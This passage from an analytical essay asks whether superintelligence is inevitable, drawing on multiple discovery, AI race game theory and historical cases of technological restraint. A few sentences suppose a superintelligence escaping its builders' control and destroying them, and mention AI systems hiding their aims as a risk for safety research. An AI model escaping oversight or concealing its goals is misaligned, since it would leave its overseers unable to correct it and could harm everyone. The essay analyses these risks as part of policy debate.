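Kelly's other main evidence comes from prehistory. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 innovations that people had made independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia and Australia. People in the Americas had also made 22 of them. Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 with the Americas included. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order was identical.

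The figures are high, but Troeng's catalogue contains only innovations that arose at least three times, so it can show that recurring inventions come in a similar order but not that most inventions recur. Kelly grants that much of the order is mechanical, since nobody can make an axe before mastering blades. He finds it more striking that pottery always came before metalwork, because he sees no such need for that order. However, people may have learned from using kilns how to reach the temperatures that metalwork requires.

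Mesoamericans put wheels on toys, but archaeologists have found no carts or potter's wheels. Kelly uses this to argue that the Americas developed independently, since visitors from the Old World would surely have brought the wheel. In *Technocalvinism*, a rebuttal of the Mechanize essay for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago uses it to argue that societies can have a good idea and not take it up. The usual explanation is that the Aztecs had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them instead of harnessing them. He adds that the Romans made remarkably durable concrete, but the recipe was then lost for nearly two thousand years.

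These examples seriously weaken the claim that societies develop the same technologies in the same order and manner. They weaken Bostrom's conjecture much less, because it requires only that people obtain a capability, not that every society obtain it or that anyone keep it. The conjecture would hold for the wheel if one society invented it, even if every other society did without it. This matters for superintelligence because a single successful project anywhere might be enough to bring about the singularity.

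Kelly makes a smaller claim than Barnett and colleagues, that only the abstract core of an invention is inevitable. Historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, so in Kelly's view electric light was inevitable, though Edison's bamboo filament was not. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently found the formula for calculating when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Four treated it as theory, two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. Kelly thinks the formula was inevitable but that what each country did with it was not, and that this mattered more. Greater-than-human intelligence is about as abstract as electric light, so someone who accepts Kelly's argument can expect it to arrive and still agree with Vinge that people can choose the initial conditions.

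### The technologies nobody built

All these lists suffer from survivorship bias because they include only technologies that people did invent. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, writes that we see only the results of past decisions and wrongly assume "that there was no other path to the present". Rejected alternatives are often missing from the record. Sandberg's own examples of ideas that were eventually realised, such as Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, have the same problem, since he chose them knowing that they had come true.

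A historian could reduce the bias by listing every design that experts had judged feasible by, say, 1950, including the failures and forgotten proposals, and counting how many exist today. Bostrom describes a way to judge feasibility that Drexler called "theoretical applied science", which uses simulations and established physical laws to work out what people could build, including things they can't build yet. Sandberg uses the term "sleeping beauties" for technologies that people knew about long before anyone invested in them, such as semaphore systems for long-distance messages. These cases count against the claim that inventions appear as soon as they become possible, but they don't show how many other known technologies remain undeveloped.

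Drago also objects that the Mechanize thesis can't be tested. Its defenders, like Vinge's, can call any successful prevention a delay, and they can also say that any technology nobody built offered no decisive advantage. He is right about the argument as it stands. Bostrom's conjecture has a similar weakness, because its defenders can call anything nobody builds unimportant. Both claims would be testable if someone first measured how much advantage a technology offered and then set a deadline for its arrival. Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they say that a quick and overwhelming advantage defeats every attempt at prevention. Superintelligence would surely offer such an advantage, but the world could run that test only once.

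Another objection is path dependence, the tendency of early choices to restrict later ones. The technology that arrives first attracts investment, sets standards and shapes the rules for its successors. Sandberg calls the completion conjecture "in a sense a denial" of path dependence, but only in the long run. He notes that most studies of the subject cover fairly short periods, so they provide little evidence on whether an abandoned path stays abandoned forever.

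Drago argues that people's choices shaped the development of AI. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a promise of $1 billion from donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that these decisions brought artificial general intelligence decades closer.

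Allan Dafoe wrote his thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people probably overstate path dependence, because some technologies were simply more viable than their rivals. He thinks a breakthrough in AI has a natural window. Before it opens, researchers don't have enough compute for the idea to work. Long afterwards, compute is so cheap that any doctoral student could stumble on it. This plausibly explains why the absence of one genius would not have stopped modern AI, and it fits the gap of about two years that Barnett and colleagues found for GPT-4. But it takes for granted that compute keeps getting cheaper, which depends on a great many people continuing to pay for better chips.

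### Why the order matters

Even if people eventually develop every possible technology, the order in which they do so can determine whether they survive. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages. There was no strong reason this could not have happened, and it would have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas. In another of his examples, space rockets come before nuclear weapons, so some people might already live beyond Earth by the time nuclear war becomes possible. He recommends what Bostrom called differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it.

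The Mechanize essay is inconsistent in saying that people can delay a technology but that the order of technologies is roughly fixed. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 2035 and a defence against it in 2040. If people delay the dangerous one by ten years, the defence arrives first. People can therefore change the order of two technologies if neither depends on the other and they can delay one more than the other. This also undermines the essay's claim that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or leave it to others, because people could also choose to hasten the work that would make automation safe.

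Dafoe agrees with the aim and gives the example of the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car, but he doubts that it is easy to achieve. Somebody has to find two paths that are both open, predict where each will lead and do work that others would not have done anyway. The last condition is hard to meet in AI safety. Researchers worried about advanced AI developed one of the main methods of training models on human feedback, but companies needed something like it to make a useful product. Dafoe suggests that without those researchers it might have arrived perhaps two years later. He advises looking for safety work that the market will not fund in time, such as preparing for AI systems that hide their aims.

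### When belief in inevitability helps to make it true

A forecast about what people will do can change what they do. A sound bank can fail because its depositors expect it to, even though each depositor who joins the queue is acting sensibly. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that predictions about AI work in a similar way. Companies and states that think human-level AI is certain to arrive feel great pressure to get it first. If it does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. They analyze the arguments but don't measure how much of the race this belief explains.

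In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, describes how the belief spreads. He calls the process a "manufacture of inevitability". Investors fund AI because human-level systems seem near, researchers join the companies where they expect the future to be built, and governments put off regulation for fear of holding back their own industry. Other kinds of AI research then lack money and people, which makes the prediction seem even more credible.

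The money and talent that O'Sullivan describes are real, and a widespread loss of faith would surely reduce both. But belief alone can't make a method work. He also complained that since the middle of the last century researchers had been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that the date kept slipping. That complaint is much less convincing a year later. AI agents now do a substantial share of the research at the leading companies, which they could not do if the technology didn't work.

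Drago asks why anyone who thinks full automation is inevitable would need to recruit people to bring it about. He notes that Karl Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to start one. Barnett and colleagues have an answer, since they think that the date is not fixed and that earlier automation would bring medical cures sooner. The Convivial Society, a newsletter on technology and culture, similarly criticizes people who claim that AI is inevitable and then use their wealth and power to impose it. It cites Ohio State University, which has made AI use mandatory, and Purdue University, which requires competence in AI for graduation. Students there will use AI whether or not they would have chosen to, and the resulting usage figures will make its spread look natural.

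The belief also affects how responsible people feel. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom the newsletter quotes, called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". An engineer who is sure that somebody else would do the same work has an excuse for doing it. The excuse is tempting because multiple discovery makes it partly true. But it works only for engineers individually, because if they all rely on it, they bring about something that they could have refused to do together.

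However, expecting superintelligence need not make people passive. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause because it expects superhuman AI so soon. People rarely campaign against a technology they think will never work. They are discouraged by the belief that nobody can stop the technology, which O'Sullivan tends to confuse with the belief that the technology is coming.

Some people complain that talk of inevitability leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives. Dafoe replies that people who hope to change history should not have "a naive model of what's possible". If they work against strong opposing pressures, they may use up all their effort and change nothing. Dafoe works for a company that is building the technology, so he has an interest in people thinking that some kinds of resistance are futile. That interest doesn't make his warning wrong, because a campaign that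 misjudges its opposition will probably fail.

Dafoe's own account of technological determinism tries to be fair to both sides. Some scholars of the 1960s to the 1980s, such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul, described technology as a force that drives people along. Later sociologists studied how particular inventions came about and found only people, with interests, quarrels and rival designs. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study single decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find a fixed direction. He compares them to scientists who study waves. One group shows that wind makes ripples, another shows that thrown rocks do, and both laugh at a colleague who says the water's height depends on the Moon. The colleague is right about the tides, despite being unable to explain how the Moon could move the sea.

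A pattern is weak evidence about the future if we don't know what causes it, because we can't tell what would end it. Determinists therefore have to explain what drives technologies to be built. Dafoe's answer is military and economic competition, which can force people to adopt a technology even if they would rather do without it.

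## Whether competition forces companies and states to build it

Dafoe accepts the old saying that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. He adds that military and economic competition pushes people through. In this theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, a society can ignore a new technology as long as its rivals do. Once one group uses the technology to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

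Competition can change what governments and companies do without a war or a bankruptcy, because they try to foresee both. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that aircraft designers use wind tunnels so that they don't have to learn from crashes. Governments and companies similarly imagine what a rival could do to them and change their plans before it happens.

### What Perry's arrival shows

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. They gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until, by his account, the Japanese had lost the technology. This lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry came to open Japan to trade, bringing steamships that moved upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to wave when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return in a year with more ships.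 After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

Japan was alone in giving up guns, while the Western powers kept improving theirs. Its history is good evidence that one country can't refuse a powerful technology forever, but it is no evidence about what happens when all the rivals refuse together. Japan also held out for two centuries, which is a long time, though being an island helped.

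Dafoe claims that his mechanism works on whole societies over decades or centuries. Scholars who study single decisions tend to miss it, because wars are rare in any one year but common over several centuries. Britain, for example, kept its local power stations, which arguably suited its politics, until the Second World War made them too costly and it adopted a more national grid. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined in the modern era, although fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments. His theory explains why few societies stay behind for good, but it can't settle whether a handful of companies and governments will build superintelligence in the next few years.

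Superintelligence also differs from Perry's steamships in that it could escape its builder's control. Competition spreads technologies that help the people who adopt them, but an escaped superintelligence could destroy its builder and all its builder's rivals, leaving no stronger society to imitate. In his thesis, Dafoe allowed for a similar case, in which a society does well against its rivals but can't sustain its environment. How hard competition pushes people towards superintelligence therefore depends on how they weigh the prize against the danger.

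### A race between two states

A simple game quantifies this dependence. Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and if both pause, each gets 0.5. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Each state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other, and both lose C if a catastrophe occurs. The table gives the average payoff to the first state.

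| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First state pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| First state races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36 − 0.28C |

When both race, there is a 72% chance (0.85 × 0.85) that neither causes a catastrophe, and each state wins half of those cases.

A state gains by breaking a mutual pause only if 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, so C must be below about 2.33. If the rival is already racing, it gains by racing too only if C is below about 2.83. Below 2.33 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused. Between 2.33 and 2.83 they are in a trust game, where each wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 2.83 each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races.

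In the trust game, a state has to judge how likely its rival is to pause. The state needs less trust in its rival when the catastrophe, whose severity is C, would be worse. If C is 2.5, the state should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 63%, and this threshold falls to 43% if C is 2.6.

This is a simplified illustration, not an estimate. In it, the states choose once, at the same time, and agree on the numbers. Still, it shows that the existence of rivals and a prize is not enough to establish that a race is inevitable.

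### Models in which a race is hard to escape

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early formal model of an AI race, with no option to pause. Each of several teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 1, teams consider another team's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 they don't care who wins.

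If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
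| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team has reason to take more risks if it knows it is weak, as does a leader who knows a rival is close. A higher μ, which makes skill matter more than risk-taking, reduces the danger in every case.

These results depend on the assumptions that no team can decline to compete, that somebody always builds the AI, and that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. The model explains well how a race erodes safety, but it can't show whether a race is inevitable because it assumes one.

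Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier result about preemption, which means moving early for fear that a rival will move first. Tan argues that because a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser alike, the harm cancels out when a state compares deploying with waiting. In what Tan calls the "suicide region", states deploy even though they expect to end up worse off, and the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan expects smaller disasters not to deter anyone, since the winner would still take everything.

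The two-state game shows when this cancellation works. Suppose only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so the total risk is 15% whether one state races or both do. Against a racing rival, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth −0.15C, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. Against a pausing rival, a state that races creates a new danger, and the threshold of 2.33 still applies. Tan's conclusion therefore holds only if the rival is already racing, which is an explicit assumption of the model, and a second racer adds little risk. This helps explain why states would find it hard to leave a race, but it doesn't show that they must start one.

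Tan contrasts this with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the choice before the race begins. According to Tan, they found that cooperation can be stable once the harm from a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of being first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) similarly found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

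### Whether states want security or supremacy

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. But if the advantage were decisive, a nuclear-armed rival that was falling behind would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. A machine that could defeat every army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the means to overthrow their own government.

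Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This threshold is very low because of the large gap between 10 and 2, which Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration.

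They also write that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer restraint. This conclusion depends on their assumption that states seek security, since in the two-state game a 15% risk doesn't stop the race if C is 2. A state that only wants to be safe values a mutual pause as much as a victory, so both are worth 1 to it. Racing against a pausing rival then yields at most 0.85, so the state never breaks the pause, even if C is zero. A state that wants supremacy values the pause less and may break it.

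Advocates of racing usually say they want security. But Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". A rival government could reasonably take that as a wish for supremacy.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for both motives in a model with four variables. These are the leading state's lead, the winner's advantage (W), the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence (C), and technological uncertainty. W runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. Four "worlds" result:

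- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** each state will pause if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.

The outcome depends heavily on the inputs to the paper's formulas. Both states race when C is below about 1.6 if they are level, the winner takes all and uncertainty is low (0.1). They are in the Trust world from there up to about 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. If one state instead has a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning a fair contest, there is a Subversion world when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, so a lead can make the leader more cautious and the laggard more reckless.

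The word "moratorium" is misleading here, because a state that pauses in this model can still win. It does so 18% of the time against an equal rival that races. If both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe. This is closer to slow and perfectly careful development than to a halt. A state that wanted the benefits of superintelligence would find a real halt less attractive. The model also assumes that one state always succeeds, since its uncertainty variable affects only which one wins.

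### Whether rivals can see each other stop

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These are the preferences of players in a trust game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what would let two such companies stop.

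In the model, each company advances until it stops for good, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading company goes further. Eventually the risk becomes so high that a company would stop even if its rival had already stopped for good and was easy to outdo. If one company stops at this point, the other will see it and stop too. Each company can work this out in advance, so neither goes past that point.

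This reasoning fails if companies take a long time to notice that a rival has stopped. Racing forever can then become the best response to a rival that races forever. Companies also race until disaster strikes if each thinks it likely enough that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. Faster detection can do harm at first, because it tempts each company to keep racing until it has seen the other stop.

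*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which companies can pause and resume AI development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, the only stable outcome is pacing, which means advancing AI only as fast as safety research. Either can be stable in between. In the simplest version, the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If racing together would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the speed of a race, both do better by pacing together once the yearly risk of disaster exceeds 10%. Each may still be tempted to break away, because a company gains more by advancing alone than by advancing together with its rival.

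Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies can hide their most capable systems for a while before deploying them, because seeing a rival stop can make it safe to stop too. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous because knowing a rival's strength can encourage a team to gamble, but they studied teams that choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the companies know how the risk grows and care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. In reality, people disagree about the risk.

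### When leaders don't believe in the danger

Governments and companies act on their own estimates of the risk. In the two-state game, a state that thinks racing carries a 1% risk instead of 15% will break a mutual pause unless C is above 49, and a state that sees no risk will race however large C is.

If one state underestimates the risk, both can end up worse off than if they had both paused. Suppose C is 5 and the true risk is 15%, but one of the states puts it at 1%. The better-informed state pauses. Its rival races, expecting a payoff of 0.94, but on average gets 0.10, less than the 0.5 it would have had if both had paused. The state that paused gets −0.75. It would do even worse by racing, so it can improve its outcome only by changing the rival's mind or stopping it by other means.

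Roussel and colleagues think leaders are becoming more worried. They cite a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, an American executive order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several governments founded. But the government actions date from 2023 and 2024, before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that his administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. Their argument, which uses no formal model, concerns three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the machine. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which would make a preventive war less likely but would also lead states to neglect the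 risk of losing control.

Experts disagree about the risk as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) follows the AI Futures Project in using 75% as its main figure for the chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. In its model, a common rule for all developers would reduce this to 5.8%. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the rule reduces it to 3.8%. The benefit is large in both cases, but it falls from 69 percentage points to 21. The paper notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of only 5 to 10%. If the true figure is that low, a much smaller prize is enough to tempt a company or a state into racing.

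### How much the winner would win

How much the winner would gain is just as uncertain. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. Trump seems to agree, since Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people may overestimate what a state would gain by racing.

The advantage would be decisive only if several conditions held. Katzke and Futerman think the new system would have to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement or interfere before the system was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues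 cite, thinks countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence. Spies could also erase a lead by stealing a copy of the finished model.

Advocates of racing face a dilemma, because states have little reason to race unless the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and that prospect also gives the losing side a reason to attack before it is too late. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would go to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, but they think it might if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. There is a precedent for taking such a risk, since the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

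They also doubt that the two leading countries are racing to superintelligence at all. They don't see the secrecy and strict controls on technology that went with the nuclear arms race. The United States has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing for survival. China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it is trying to get there first, though secret projects could exist. But if American leaders talk as though China were racing, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race too, and the Americans would have helped create the prisoner's dilemma.

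### Many actors and the unilateralist's curse

Two states might come to trust each other, but many groups may be able to build a superintelligence. If each of n groups has a chance p of building one in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, the chance in a year is 41% for five groups and 99.997% for 100 groups. Over five years, even five groups would have a 93% chance. To keep the combined chance for five groups below 1% a year, each group's chance could be no more than about 0.2%.

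The formula is correct, but like the argument from multiple discovery, it assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. A ban that bound every group would break that assumption. Research groups also share methods and suppliers, so they can all fail for the same reason. If there is a 50% chance that some necessary idea is still missing this year, in which case every group fails, then the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 50%, no matter how many try. If all the groups succeed or fail together, 100 groups are no more likely to succeed than one.

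The calculation also depends on how many groups could succeed. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects could not afford the compute that frontier AI needs today, so their p is close to zero. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If that happens, n will rise, and controls that work on five companies may not work on 5,000.

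Rendall and colleagues also warn of the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several groups can act without the others' agreement, the least cautious group decides the outcome, even if every group means well. Suppose that launching a system would be a mistake, and that each of five careful laboratories has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each laboratory decides for itself, the chance that at least one launches is 58%. If three of the five have to agree, it falls to 3%. These figures again assume independent judgements. If the laboratories all rely on the same flawed safety test, requiring a majority won't prevent the mistake.

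The curse comes from honest mistakes, so groups can reduce it by sharing evidence and deferring to one another. These measures would not stop a group that knowingly launches for its own gain. A single state can also help by finding a reliable way to control advanced AI and sharing it. Other states would have good reason to use it, since no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

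### "If we don't, someone else will"

The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the common argument that we shouldn't stop because a rival company or China would build it instead, which would be worse. The post disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if it is one, the argument holds only under certain conditions.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers that as disastrous as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will build the superintelligence, because 10% is less than 20%.

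This works only if building first prevents China from building. If China would go ahead anyway with the same 20% risk, the total risk if the United States also builds is 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), so it would be safer not to. The 20% also has to be independent of what the United States does. If an American project provoked a Chinese one, the Americans would be creating the danger they cite to justify building. If an agreement could reduce the figure to 5%, refraining would be better even if building first would stop China.

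A company that uses this argument therefore has to show that its rivals would build the system at about the same time anyway, that its own version would be substantially safer, and that its work would not speed up the others. The first claim is often plausible when there are several strong competitors. The second is hard to check, because every company can believe it about itself and they can't all be right. The third is the most doubtful, since companies learn from one another's products and a new success attracts more investment to the whole industry.

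If a company races only because others do, it should welcome a rule that slows everyone equally. It should also let outsiders see how capable its unreleased systems are, so that rivals know when it has stopped. Whether it does both is a reasonable test of its sincerity. Amodei called for slower development in September. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. People in a trust game would do this, but voicing support carries little risk while no rule exists, and a company that hoped to keep racing could say the same.

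## Technologies that people have held back

Competition gives companies and states a strong reason to build powerful technologies, but they don't always build them. Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology despite an incentive to do so. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many possible cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). One is the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb, which was never built. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

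People can hold back a technology by never developing it, leaving it unused once developed, delaying it, or confining it to a few owners. Nobody ever built Teller's bomb. Italy built nuclear power stations and then closed them. Researchers deliberately infected volunteers with Covid-19, but only after vaccines were available. Just nine countries have nuclear weapons. Only a technology that stayed undeveloped forever would contradict Bostrom's completion conjecture. Confining a technology to a few owners does little good if any one of them could cause a global disaster.

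### Three technologies worth billions

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases of people holding back in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In each case, somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product because it fears lawsuits would not count. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

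Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006, scientists had a taboo against publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist and journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than fifty a year. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither took place. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so governments rarely fund it, and environmental groups persuade officials to refuse permission for particular experiments. Without experiments, nobody can gather the evidence of safety that governments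 want before they act.

Only some countries have held back nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. In the United States, local protesters stopped individual plants, but regulators did more to stop the industry as a whole by repeatedly tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year but save almost no money. Germany's government decided to close its plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Closing half of them cost about $3.4 billion a year and caused about 1,100 deaths a year, while saving $0.2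 billion a year on waste and the risk of accidents. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, when 94% voted against new reactors.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that such trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The study seems to assume the same benefit for every month gained, since the higher figure is exactly eight times the lower. Medical ethics and the boards that enforce it delayed these trials during the pandemic, but Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes challenge trials as standard practice in testing vaccines for malaria and dengue.

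The sums are large, but it is hard to say who would have received the money. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of the three studies, gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation. A large country that cooled the planet by itself would gain about $10 billion a year, or 0.1% to 1% of the worldwide benefit. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same price or less. Pfizer and Moderna would probably have sold about as many doses if their vaccines had come out two months earlier. People who gave up these technologies were often giving up somebody else's gains, which is much easier than giving up their own. But governments are supposed to care about gains spread across the whole population, and they also held back.

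The summary also explains how restraint can last. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they are inclined to refuse. Restraint can also keep a technology expensive. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a constant fraction. When companies built fewer plants, engineers learned less about building them cheaply. This neglect helped to make American nuclear power more expensive, although Bostrom expected general progress to make neglected technologies easier to develop. South Korea kept building plants, and builds them for about a quarter of the American cost.

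### Bans that held and bans that failed

Sandberg collected a wider range of attempts, many of which had nothing to do with safety.

| Technology | Attempt to restrain it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Margarine | Canada banned it from 1886 to 1949, largely to please dairy farmers | The ban ended |
| Recreational drugs | Most governments ban or restrict them | Use is widespread, but scientific research on them fell sharply |
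| Strong encryption | The US government restricted exports in the 1990s | It spread anyway |
| Embryonic stem cells | Congress barred most federal funding in 1996 | States and private funders paid instead |
| Online gambling | A 2006 US law stopped banks from processing payments | Some people evade it, but the American market stayed small |
| Digital audio tape | The music industry secured limits on home recorders | Consumers could not make high-fidelity recordings |
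| Genetically modified crops | The European Union banned or restricted them | They spread little there |
| Military weather modification | A 1977 treaty banned it | No militarily useful version exists |
| Blinding lasers | A 1995 protocol banned their use as weapons | Interest is low, though armies have lasers that dazzle |

Encryption was especially hard to restrain because it is software. The American government classified it as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted a chip with a back door for officials. Barnett and colleagues note that these efforts collapsed within five years as people shared the software over the internet.

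The ban on blinding lasers is more encouraging. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, it was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. The weather treaty is weaker evidence. American forces had tried cloud seeding during the Vietnam War, but it was unreliable, so governments gave up little by renouncing it.

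Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Online gambling had a single point of enforcement because officials could police a few banks much more easily than millions of gamblers. Sandberg also finds that bans affect research and business more than use, because researchers generally work in the open and depend on grants and a good reputation, while drug dealers are already breaking the law.

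These conditions are sensible, but Sandberg derived them from the cases they explain, so those cases can't also be used to test them. The condition about demand is also close to the claim that people can give up what they don't want. And none of the bans he studied was completely effective.

### Human cloning and edited embryos

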